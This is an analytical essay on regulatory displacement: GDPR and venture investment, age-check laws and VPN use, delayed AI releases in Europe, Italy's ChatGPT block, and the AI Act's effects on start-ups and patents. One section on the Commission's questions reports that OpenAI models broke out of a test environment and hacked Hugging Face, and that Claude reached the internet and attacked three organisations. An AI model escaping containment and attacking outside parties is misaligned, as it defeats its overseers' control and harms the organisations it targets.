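The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on how organisations collect and use personal data, became enforceable in May 2018. It makes start-ups that depend on such data riskier to invest in, because they may have to change their products or pay fines. An investor in California can avoid that risk by backing a start-up in Texas.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare start-ups in 24 European countries, including Britain, with start-ups in the United States. After May 2018, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison group, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. Deals led by European investors fell by less, and that estimate was only weakly significant.

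American-led deals fell most for new and data-related start-ups. They fell by about 23 percent for start-ups that had never raised venture capital, compared with 16 percent where an earlier lead investor was investing again. They fell by 25 percent for data-related start-ups and 15 percent for the rest. These percentages are converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

ITIF (2025), the think tank that later published Nagrath's report on the AI Act, cited the 13 percent figure, but the study behind it has since changed its method. The latest version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), uses a three-way comparison like the one used for stem cells, comparing industries that depend more and less on data, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. Financing rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2 percent in the European industries most exposed to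 the law.

This design is better because anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weaker economy, cancels out. But the 19.2 percent is only a relative decline. If American investors had moved money from European advertising start-ups to European battery start-ups, the estimate would show a loss for the exposed industries even though the money had stayed in Europe.

American investors partly made up for the decline through syndication, joining deals led by European investors, who could do most of the checking and deal with the unfamiliar law. In the earlier version of the study, the number of such deals rose by about 10 percent, but the total amount invested in them didn't rise significantly. That version also reports a rise of 37 percentage points in the probability of a joint deal, which can't be right, because the regression coefficient behind it (0.206 in a probit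 model) implies a rise of at most about 8 points.

Some of the lost investment also came back. The number of deals involving American investors was down as much as 26 percent in the first ten months, but about 15 percent at the end of 2019. The study's data end there, so they don't show whether the rest came back later.

Jian Jia and Liad Wagman, who co-wrote the earlier version, disclosed support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy research group. Wagman also co-wrote the latest version. The funding is a reason to want other economists to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Repeating the work is especially important because the estimates depend on the choice of comparison group.

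The study is good evidence that the GDPR made Europe less attractive to American investors. It is much weaker evidence of displacement, because it doesn't track whether the money they would have invested in Europe went elsewhere. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarizes the study's earlier version, includes a graph showing American investors' monthly deals in Europe falling from around 80 to 50 while their deals at home rise from about 200 to 350. Even if every lost European deal had been replaced by one in the US, that would explain only a fifth of the growth at home.

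Some of the money may have moved to other start-ups within Europe. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found that investment in European start-ups fell by 36 percent after the GDPR, but rose by 50 percent for those working in privacy and security, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. An AI safety law could help companies that test models or protect them from theft.

Jia and colleagues suggest that promising start-ups may eventually leave Europe to find investors, but they have no data on start-ups moving. They also don't show that the American companies that gained were more careless with personal data. American start-ups must also follow the GDPR if they serve customers in Europe, so investors who switch to them haven't necessarily escaped the law.

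### Users who avoid age checks

Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to check their users' ages in January 2023, and more than 20 other American states followed. Some sites complied and others didn't, so researchers could see whether users moved to the sites that didn't. This is the most direct measurement here of people switching to a less careful provider, because the less careful provider is the site that ignores the law. In the other cases, researchers would still have to find out how careful those who gained from the rules were.

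Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data for the two largest pornography sites in the United States, only one of which complied with state age-verification laws. Using synthetic control, they compared states that had these laws with a blend of states that did not. They published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a method that gave a striking answer, and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions.

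Three months after the laws passed, searches for the complying site were down 51 percent and searches for the non-complying one were up 48.1 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, were up 23.6 percent.

The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. If there had originally been 100 searches for the complying site and 50 for the other, the first would have lost 51 and the second would have gained only 24. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Lang and colleagues checked that the two usually rise and fall together, but people may search more often for an unfamiliar site than for one they use every day.

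Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by tracking individual people's browsing. They studied what happened when Pornhub and other prominent sites responded to the laws by blocking everyone in the affected states. The table shows what became of every 100 hours people had previously spent on the top pornography sites.

| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
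| Continued on non-complying sites that had never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The complying sites actually lost only 20 hours, and 10 of those moved to non-complying sites, so the leakage rate was 50 percent. That rate makes the laws look more effective than they were, because 40 of the 50 hours that the restrictions should have affected continued in some form, mostly through people using a VPN to reach the same sites as before. VPN users avoided the law without switching to a less careful company.

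Total time on the sites fell by only 10 percent. It's not clear that the laws failed, though, because they were meant to protect children, and Google's search data don't distinguish children from adults. A review by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that adults' use of VPNs had grown considerably in some places, but found no similar evidence for children. It described the evidence on whether age checks drive people to less safe services as mixed.

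Pornhub's owner, Aylo, makes the displacement argument itself, warning in a statement quoted by the digital rights group EFF that age-check laws would push users to non-complying sites "unless properly enforced". Aylo has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the browsing data partly support the claim. The statement also implies the remedy, which is to enforce the law against the other sites, since users can switch to them only while the state lets those sites ignore it.

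### Why AI users have less reason to switch

Users of a pornography site notice an age check immediately, because they either have to hand over an identity document or find the site blocked. Most duties in frontier AI laws fall on the developer. A chatbot's users don't see the risk assessment its developer files with a regulator, and have no reason to leave because of it. They would notice if a safety rule made the chatbot refuse more requests, raised its price or delayed its next version.

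Switching is also much harder for many AI customers than for visitors to pornography sites, which are mostly free and offer similar content. Half the viewing time was already on sites that never restricted access. A company that has built a frontier model into its software has to test a replacement, rewrite some of its code and perhaps accept worse results. The comparison is closest for someone who wants help with something regulated models refuse to do. That person may care little about quality and needs only one capable model without the restriction.

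Being careful can also mean several things. A site that doesn't check ages is less careful by the standard of the age-check laws, but the studies don't show whether it is worse at removing illegal videos or protecting its users' data. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes no safety report could have a model that is harder to misuse than one from a developer that publishes a long report.

### Who moved, and for how long

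Very few people in these cases relocated. About 60 BASF jobs seem to have moved across the Atlantic, but the American scientists found donors and foreign co-authors, the investors chose different start-ups, and most of the affected website users installed a VPN or kept using one they already had. A government that looked only for departing companies would have missed nearly all of these responses.

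Organizations with the most resources often coped best. Harvard could pay for a separate laboratory, while a less wealthy university had to wait or give up. European start-ups that already had an American investor lost less than those looking for their first. If AI follows the same pattern, a strict law would hold back a new European developer more than it would Google. The new developer might be at least as careful, so losing it wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

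The stem-cell and investment effects also faded without any government repealing the rules. American stem-cell research caught up while Bush's policy was still in force, and American investors were returning to Europe within two years of the GDPR taking effect. Estimates from the first year of a rule can therefore exaggerate its lasting effect. For age checks, Lang and colleagues' main results cover only three months, which is too short to tell whether users later came back.

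But the displacement argument can hold in AI even if the effect is temporary. American stem-cell research took about six years to recover, and no disaster resulted from another country publishing first. OpenAI and Abiri both think America's lead in AI is short, so a temporary slowdown could be enough to lose it, even if American developers later fully adapted to the rules.

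## AI models delayed, withheld or banned in Europe

Critics of European regulation often point to AI products that Americans can use and Europeans can't. For years the evidence was a handful of well-known cases, but *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now provides a count. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and shows whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all.

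| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for one web app | None |

Roughly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time. The other 11 percent were late or never came. A model that came a week late counts the same in that figure as one that never came, so it is a poor measure of how much Europeans missed.

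GovAI ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and reports a single case in which the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model. Anthropic released the web app for Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after its American launch, but software developers in both places could build the model into their products from the first day. This suggests that the obstacle was offering a consumer service rather than the model itself.

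Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, though this excludes models offered only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. GovAI suggests that the companies now have experienced compliance teams and more to gain from selling widely, and that regulators have explained more clearly how data protection law applies to chatbots. It adds that American national security controls, like the June order against Anthropic, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

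### Why data protection law caused most of the delays

GovAI lists 68 delays, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately, and used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each. It attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

GovAI calls these judgements tentative, and they may attribute too many delays to regulation. The public explanation for a delay often comes from the company itself, and blaming European law is less embarrassing than admitting to a shortage of chips. The true share could be somewhat below 56 in 68, but many of the attributions would have to be wrong to change the overall conclusion.

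The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. For AI training, the realistic grounds are consent and "legitimate interest", which requires the company to show that people's rights don't outweigh its reasons for using the data. Asking hundreds of millions of people for consent is hardly practical, so whether companies can train on personal data depends largely on whether regulators accept legitimate interest.

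*AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) describes Meta's 2024 plan to train its Llama models on its users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In May, Meta told users that it would include posts going back to 2007 unless they objected. A campaign group complained to 11 national regulators in June. Meta paused the plan in the EU on 14 June, at the request of the Irish regulator that supervises it, and also paused it in Britain.

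Britain had kept broadly the same law after leaving the EU, but the pause there lasted only about three months. Meta made it easier for users to object and gave them more time, and in September it announced that it would go ahead. The British regulator hadn't formally approved the plan, but it didn't block it. In the EU, the Irish regulator referred the question to the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. The board took until 17 December to publish an opinion, which still left individual cases to each national authority. Arnal counts 46 authorities that could reach different views, including 16 in the German states.

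Arnal concludes that the problem is how the EU implements the law, not the law itself, and GovAI's figures support this. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. A safety law could cause delays for the same reasons. Developers may find a demanding test with clear instructions easier to comply with than a mild duty that several dozen authorities interpret differently.

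GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, partly because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the dataset's 96 months. Those duties were in force at the start of 2026, and no public release was delayed or kept out of Europe in that period. But the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, because its enforcement powers began two months after the dataset ends. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

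GovAI counted releases, not how many people or companies used the models. Its count doesn't by itself establish Markeviciute's claim, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that the rules are "stalling AI adoption".

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

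Italy's suspension of ChatGPT was sudden and affected no other country, which made it a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used it to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block.

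They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. That figure refers to one unusual measure, the chance that a programmer published a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4 percent. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

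A larger version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), has since replaced this one. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something during the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. The well-known 50 percent fall is therefore a poor basis for claims about how much a ban harms productivity.

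Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, because the block didn't affect it. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but this is doubtful because Google didn't launch Bard in the EU until that July.

Other Italians looked for ways around the block. In the earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to compare Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale, where 100 is the busiest day of the period. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. One measure of use of an anonymity network rose by about 9 percent, while another barely changed.

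As with the American age-check laws, people who got around the block kept using the same service, so they didn't switch to a less careful developer. The study doesn't show how many others did switch. It covers programmers for about a week, and a longer ban would have given them more reason to find a permanent replacement.

Italy later also banned the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations. Data protection law can therefore restrict the foreign rivals that customers might otherwise turn to, at least if those rivals serve Europeans directly.

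### Launches since the summer of 2026

Companies have kept holding some AI products back from Europe since GovAI's data ended. The best-documented cases are assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) rather than new models.

Google expanded its Gemini Spark agent to more than 160 countries in July 2026 but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain and Nigeria. Spark can use a customer's saved passwords and accounts to carry out tasks online. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Spark was still unavailable in Europe in September, although European subscribers were paying the same prices as Americans. Google gave no reason. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it isn't law in Britain, Switzerland or Nigeria.

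Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for its decision to withhold its new version of Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU. The act is a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to rivals, and Apple objected to giving competing assistants the same access as its own. It said in June that regulators had rejected every compromise it proposed, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026).

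Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September and in Britain in November, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026). In *Meet Muse* (2026), Meta announced the EU launch on 7 December, 90 days after the American launch.

Of these three cases, only Apple's has a stated legal cause, which is a competition law. None of the three shows that the AI Act's safety duties have kept a model out of Europe since August. But four months is a short time, and the Commission has not yet fined a developer under those duties.

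### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are the first real test of enforcement. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient. It sent each company a request for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October.

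Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed whether the Act covers such research, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

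If the Commission's reading prevails, developers that sell models in Europe will face questions about what happens inside their laboratories, wherever those are. That would raise the cost of serving European customers and might give developers more reason to withhold their riskiest models from Europe. If the exemption holds, developers can keep testing as they do now.

### Caution or pressure?

Oona Lagercrantz of CEPA writes that many European policymakers believe American companies delay launches in Europe to make a political point and undermine the rules. The companies say they are being cautious while the law is unclear.

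Some of the companies' behaviour looks like pressure on the EU. When Meta withheld a Llama model that could handle images and sound, it blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". In September 2024 it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, that urged the EU to modernise the GDPR and warned that otherwise others would build on technology that Europeans wouldn't have. Meta also has the highest rate of delays in GovAI's dataset, and it later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

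But Meta also has unusually good legal reasons to be careful. It owns two of the largest collections of personal posts in the world and wanted to train on them. The Irish regulator had asked it to stop, and had issued 87 percent of the GDPR fines across the EU, most of them against Meta, according to the regulator's 2023 annual report. A company in that position would probably delay some launches even if it had no interest in politics.

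The pattern across all four companies also fits caution better than political pressure. Delays were more common where the legal questions were hardest, such as training on personal data and handling images or sound, whereas a company that only wanted to embarrass Brussels could have withheld any popular product. Delays were rarer in Britain, where the regulator gave quicker answers, and became rarer in the EU as regulators clarified the rules. Google's silence about Spark is also odd if the company wanted to apply pressure, since it gave politicians no complaint to act on.

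A company can have both motives. It may delay a product because its lawyers are worried, then use the delay in its lobbying. Most of the products Lagercrantz discusses, including OpenAI's voice mode for ChatGPT, were later released or scheduled for release in Europe, so the value of the market usually outweighed both the legal worry and the political campaign. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, was content with that outcome. She said companies might have to launch "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else".

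John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to count such delays as a drawback when they design AI rules. That seems right whatever the developer's motive for the delay, because a European company waiting for a useful model loses just as much either way. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy, since clearer guidance would shorten a delay caused by legal uncertainty but wouldn't satisfy a developer holding out for a weaker law.

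### Where the delayed models came from

None of these cases involves a developer moving. All four companies in GovAI's dataset are American, and withholding a finished model from Europe doesn't change where they trained it. When Meta paused its plan to use Europeans' posts, it kept developing Llama without those posts.

The delays could still have caused substitution, but GovAI didn't study what people used while they waited.

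There is little sign that developers have lost their lead either. A developer that launches late in Europe loses some revenue and user feedback, but its researchers can still start on the next model. A European rule that made a company postpone its launch everywhere would threaten its lead more, but GovAI's method would miss this because it measures delays relative to the American launch. A model that reached both markets three months late would count as on time.

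GovAI's dataset includes no developers based in Europe, although they are the ones most likely to leave because of European rules. A Paris company has to follow the same data protection law as Meta when it trains a model, but it would lose far more than Meta does by withholding the model in Europe, because Europe is its home market.

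## Start-ups, investment and patents since the AI Act was proposed

Most evidence on how the AI Act affects European AI companies concerns start-ups. Some researchers have counted new companies, patents and medical devices to see whether the Act did any damage, while trade groups and public bodies have asked founders what they plan to do. Their findings range from a clear loss to a European boom.

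Almost all the statistical evidence comes from years before anyone had duties under the Act. It therefore measures reactions to a proposal, which may be stronger or weaker than reactions to a law.

### Fewer new companies than in America

The main evidence of a loss is a difference-in-differences comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, using data from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The result holds under several changes to the method, including comparisons with the rest of the world. If the Act caused the fall, it discouraged people from starting companies years before regulators could fine anyone under it.

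The GDPR left only a slight and temporary dip in the same data. That is odd, because the GDPR came with fines and the AI Act was still a draft. Perhaps founders of AI companies feared a law about AI much more than a law about data, but something else that happened after 2021 may also help explain the difference.

The American AI boom is one possible explanation for the difference in the Crunchbase comparison. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* (Marchesi and Tang, work in progress) finds that the number of new American companies rose significantly between late 2021 and late 2023 in industries whose tasks AI could help with. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) puts the increase at 20 percent relative to less exposed industries, and finds that a growing share of the new companies sold AI products. The Crunchbase comparison wrongly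 attributes to the Act any part of this boom that Europe would have missed anyway.

The other possible explanation is slow reporting. Databases of this kind often add a company only after it raises money or attracts press coverage. Suppose 100 AI start-ups are founded every year on each side of the Atlantic, and the database eventually lists 80 of each. If American start-ups raise money sooner, the database might so far list 60 of the American start-ups from the latest year and 45 of the European ones. The American count would then appear to have fallen by 20 and the European count by 35. Comparing the two falls would suggest that Europe had lost 15 start-ups, even though the number founded had not changed.

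Any founders who registered in Delaware instead of France because of the Act would widen the gap further, since the comparison would count each of them twice, as one fewer start-up in France and one more in the United States. This does not mean there was no decline, but the decline is better evidence that a gap opened after 2021 than that the Act caused it.

### What the patent figures compare

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that EU rules did not suppress innovation and, when combined with industrial policy, encouraged it. They counted applications to the European Patent Office for neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning. Applications from the EU grew by 97.9 percent around the time the AI Act was proposed, and those from the United States grew by 78.6 percent.

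The growth rates compare the average for 2016 to 2020 with the single year 2021. In a fast-growing field, this produces a high growth rate for almost any recent year. If a country files 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 applications in the first five years, an average of 60, and then 119 in 2021, the method reports growth of 98 percent, even though the yearly increase fell from 20 to 19. Europe's 97.9 percent therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown caused by the Act.

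The year 2021 is also a poor choice, because its first months came before the proposal and companies had probably begun much of the research behind that year's patent applications even earlier. The growth comparison would have been more useful if it had run to 2022, as the paper's table of AI inventors does.

Tomić and Dragičević's figures show patent applications from the rest of the world growing by 102.3 percent, slightly faster than Europe's, although they write that the EU did not lag behind the United States or other comparators. In a separate comparison with Britain, which the Act doesn't bind, EU applications for AI patents grew by 87 percent and British ones by 51 percent. These counts make a sudden collapse in European patenting unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest loss.

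The paper also reports that Europe still leads when only high-quality patents are counted, with growth of 126.7 percent against 104.9 percent. But it defines a high-quality patent as one with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. This definition measures international collaboration at least as much as quality, so a patent by a team spread across France, Germany and Belgium qualifies, but one by a team spread across three US states does not.

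As a firmer test, the paper compares the EU with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries in which the United States makes up about half and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland have smaller shares. After the proposal, the EU's AI patent share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic control's. The paper then repeats the exercise for each of 11 comparison countries, none of which had passed such a law. The EU's result was the seventh most extreme of the 12, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583.

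With only 12 places to rank, the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, since even first place would have given a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. Tomić and Dragičević accept that one year of data prevents stronger claims about the AI Act, and they don't rely on this test alone.

They also acknowledge that the EU was spending money on technology while it wrote the rules. Their measures of AI regulation and industrial policy have a correlation above 0.95, so no regression can separate their effects. But some of that spending came too late to explain the result. The EU adopted its €43 billion Chips Act in 2023, two years after the last patents in the growth comparison.

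The paper argues that companies respond to policy signals as they accumulate. Its evidence is that AI patents rose along with the cumulative number of EU policy documents on AI, which had reached 17 by 2023. But a cumulative count can only go up, and AI patents were rising nearly everywhere, so they could both have risen without one causing the other. The regression controls for a steady trend over time, but machine learning progressed unevenly, and both inventors and the officials writing policy documents were responding to that progress.

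Patents would be a weak guide to frontier development even with better dates. Frontier developers get ahead through chips, data and engineering knowledge, much of which they would rather keep secret than publish in a patent. These figures also count a patent on a neural network that sorts parcels the same as one on a new way of training the largest models.

### Inventors who may never have moved

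The London paper also claims to have found a net flow of AI talent from America to Europe, which would contradict the usual account of a brain drain to America. It uses the addresses on patent applications, which name the inventors and the applicant, usually the company that will own the patent. The researchers counted applications in which the inventors and the applicant were on different sides of the Atlantic.

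| AI patents at the European Patent Office | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor in the US, applicant in the EU | 80.9 | 101.2 | 98.3 |
| Inventor in the EU, applicant in the US | 33.5 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Difference | 47.4 | 29.0 | 21.7 |

The fractions arise because a patent with several inventors is split between their countries. A positive difference means European companies owned more American inventions than American companies owned European ones.

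A patent can appear in this table without anyone having moved. If a German carmaker runs a laboratory in California, its Californian engineers count as a flow from the US to the EU. An engineer who leaves Munich for a job at Google in California drops out of the table, because the inventor and the applicant are then both based in the US. The table therefore misses the most familiar kind of brain drain. Reading the figures as a flow of talent would also require explaining why Europe's advantage fell by more than half in four years.

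Senior AI specialists do appear to be leaving Europe. Euronews (2026) reported a substantial net outflow, citing research by the organisation Interface on Germany and France. Europe still gained technology workers overall in 2024, according to the investment firm Atomico, but only about 26,000, half as many as in 2022. These figures don't show why people left, but pay is an obvious reason. A founder of a German healthcare start-up said in 2022 that fellow graduates who had joined large American technology companies earned twice as much.

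### Research spending and medical devices

The London paper attributes only 1.7 percent of the gap between European and American research spending to regulation. This estimate is based on data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, with spending measured as a share of GDP. The paper attributes much larger shares to fragmented capital markets (51 percent), the mix of industries (48 percent) and public research funding (34 percent). The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap.

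The measure of regulation is the OECD's index of product-market rules, which covers matters such as how hard it is to start a business and compete with existing ones. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent. It may be a fair answer to whether Europe spends less on research because its markets are over-regulated, but it isn't evidence about the AI Act, because the index doesn't measure AI law.

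Tomić and Dragičević check their patent results against total research spending and find no contradiction, but spending grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States. Between 2018–20 and 2021–23, it rose from 2.13 to 2.22 percent of GDP in the EU and from 3.21 to 3.55 percent in the United States. The EU's increase was therefore 0.25 percentage points smaller, which is the difference-in-differences estimate. The Act is probably not the cause, because the gap was already widening at about the same yearly pace around the introduction of the GDPR. But a researcher who counts faster patent growth in the Act's favour should apply the same reasoning to slower spending growth.

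European companies' research spending on digital services, perhaps a more reliable measure, stayed between 15 and 18 percent of the American level from 2010 to 2022. Europe was already far behind a decade before the Act was proposed, and the proposal made no visible difference to the gap.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) covered only healthcare. It compared approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings, and venture capital for healthcare AI companies before and after the Act was announced, using six years of data. It found no sustained, statistically significant change. The exception was the OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed, but that difference isn't by itself a change over time.

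Any effect of the AI Act is hard to detect in healthcare, because a device that reached the market in 2022 may have been in development for years and medical AI was already heavily regulated. The German healthcare founder, whose company was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure, expected to wait about a year for certification under the existing medical-device law and to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for it. The AI Act's duties for medical products don't apply until August 2028, so a company deciding in 2022 whether to finish a nearly complete device could reasonably ignore them.

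| Measure | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI start-ups | EU and US, before and after April 2021 | EU fell relative to the US | The American boom and slow reporting affect the same years |
| Growth in AI patents | Average of 2016–20 with 2021 alone | EU up 97.9%, US up 78.6% | Could hide a slowdown |
| AI patent share | EU and a blend of four countries | EU 3.8 points higher, p = 0.583 | One year of data and few comparison countries |
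| Research spending | 33 countries, 2005–2023 | Regulation explains 1.7% of the gap with the US | The index of regulation doesn't cover AI law |
| Medical AI | Six years around the announcement | No sustained significant change | Duties were still years away |

The loss of start-ups and the growth in patents may both be real. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so established companies could keep filing patents while fewer people started new ones. That would be bad for competition in Europe, but it would be displacement only if the people who would have founded companies there founded them elsewhere instead.

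### A few deals decide the investment totals

A few large deals can dominate investment figures, which makes it harder to tell from them whether money is leaving Europe. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. If ordinary AI start-ups in a country raised €1 billion a year and one other company raised €2.7 billion, the national total would fall by 73 percent if that company raised nothing the next year, even if the start-ups raised as much as before.

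The way researchers group the data matters nearly as much. About 65 percent of European venture capital for AI in 2025 appeared to go into computing infrastructure, but most of that came from a single entry in the data. In the EU's 27 member countries alone, the share was 27.8 percent. Investment in those countries also did not rebound above its 2021 level. This is consistent with the Act having driven investors away, but 2021 was also the peak of a general boom in venture capital, and investment fell in many places after interest rates rose.

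The EU's share of AI investment was already small in 2021. Global investment in AI start-ups more than doubled that year, and the United States received 53 percent of it, China 23 percent and the EU 6 percent, according to OECD figures quoted in a 2022 survey of founders. By November 2025, AI accounted for nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). Because the EU entered this boom with weak capital markets, it would probably have fallen behind under any AI law.

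### What founders say they will do

Founders sound much more worried about the AI Act than most of the statistics suggest. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 start-ups in six EU countries in October and November 2022. About half of them expected the Act to slow their AI work. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, sponsored the survey, and start-up centres and national AI associations in several countries took part.

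The survey's most repeated figure is unreliable. In the summary, 16 percent of the start-ups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU, but in the main text the figure is around 12 percent, and about 16 percent expected to benefit. Somebody may have mixed up the two groups, or the percentages may have different bases. The question allowed several answers and drew 142, so 18 answers would be 16 percent of the start-ups but 13 percent of the answers. Either figure also combines founders who might move with founders who might stop, and only the first group could cause relocation.

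The healthcare founder belonged to neither group. The company also made AI for music, and the founder was seriously considering dropping the medical work to concentrate on music. Europe would then have lost a useful medical product without another country gaining one.

Many of the answers depended on how the start-ups interpreted a draft of the Act. Between a third and a half thought their main product would count as "high-risk", whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. A third of the start-ups hadn't familiarised themselves with the Act before the survey, and Liebl and Klein didn't test whether respondents had classified their products correctly.

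The survey contains one report of an actual move. An investor said their fund had shifted the parent company of an EU start-up working on high-risk AI to the United States because of the risk of "this kind of regulations". Another investor, who also blamed the rules directly, advised founders to put their intellectual property into an American parent company.

Four years later, CCIA Europe's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) reported that 24 percent of founders had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation. CCIA Europe is a trade group for technology companies that campaigns for simpler EU rules. Its partner DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, conducted the survey. The 155 respondents, founders and senior managers, came through DutchBasecamp's network, partner organisations and open participation. Founders with a grievance had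 more reason to reply, and CCIA Europe doesn't present the result as an estimate for all European start-ups.

Twenty-four percent of 155 is about 37 people, but the figure doesn't show how many of them had moved and how many had only considered it. Atomico's 2025 survey of founders, investors and employees counted the two groups separately. According to South Summit's *Why European Startups Don't Scale*, 15 percent of founders in that survey had moved their headquarters to another country, while 42 percent had considered it and stayed. If the 37 people divided in the same proportions, about 10 had moved, or 6 percent of the 155.

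Electron Libre's *For tech startups, the European Single Market remains largely a fiction* interprets the survey as a complaint about differences between national rules more than about how strict they are, so the AI Act may not have been what bothered respondents. More than half of them had avoided an EU country because of regulatory concerns. However, ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that founders often mentioned uncertainty about AI Act duties that didn't yet apply to them. That supports the idea that a proposal can do damage before it becomes law.

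Surveys of Europeans alone can't show how much of this is peculiar to Europe, but the App Association, another trade group, surveyed small technology companies in both Europe and the United States. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the European companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of the American ones. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60 percent alone.

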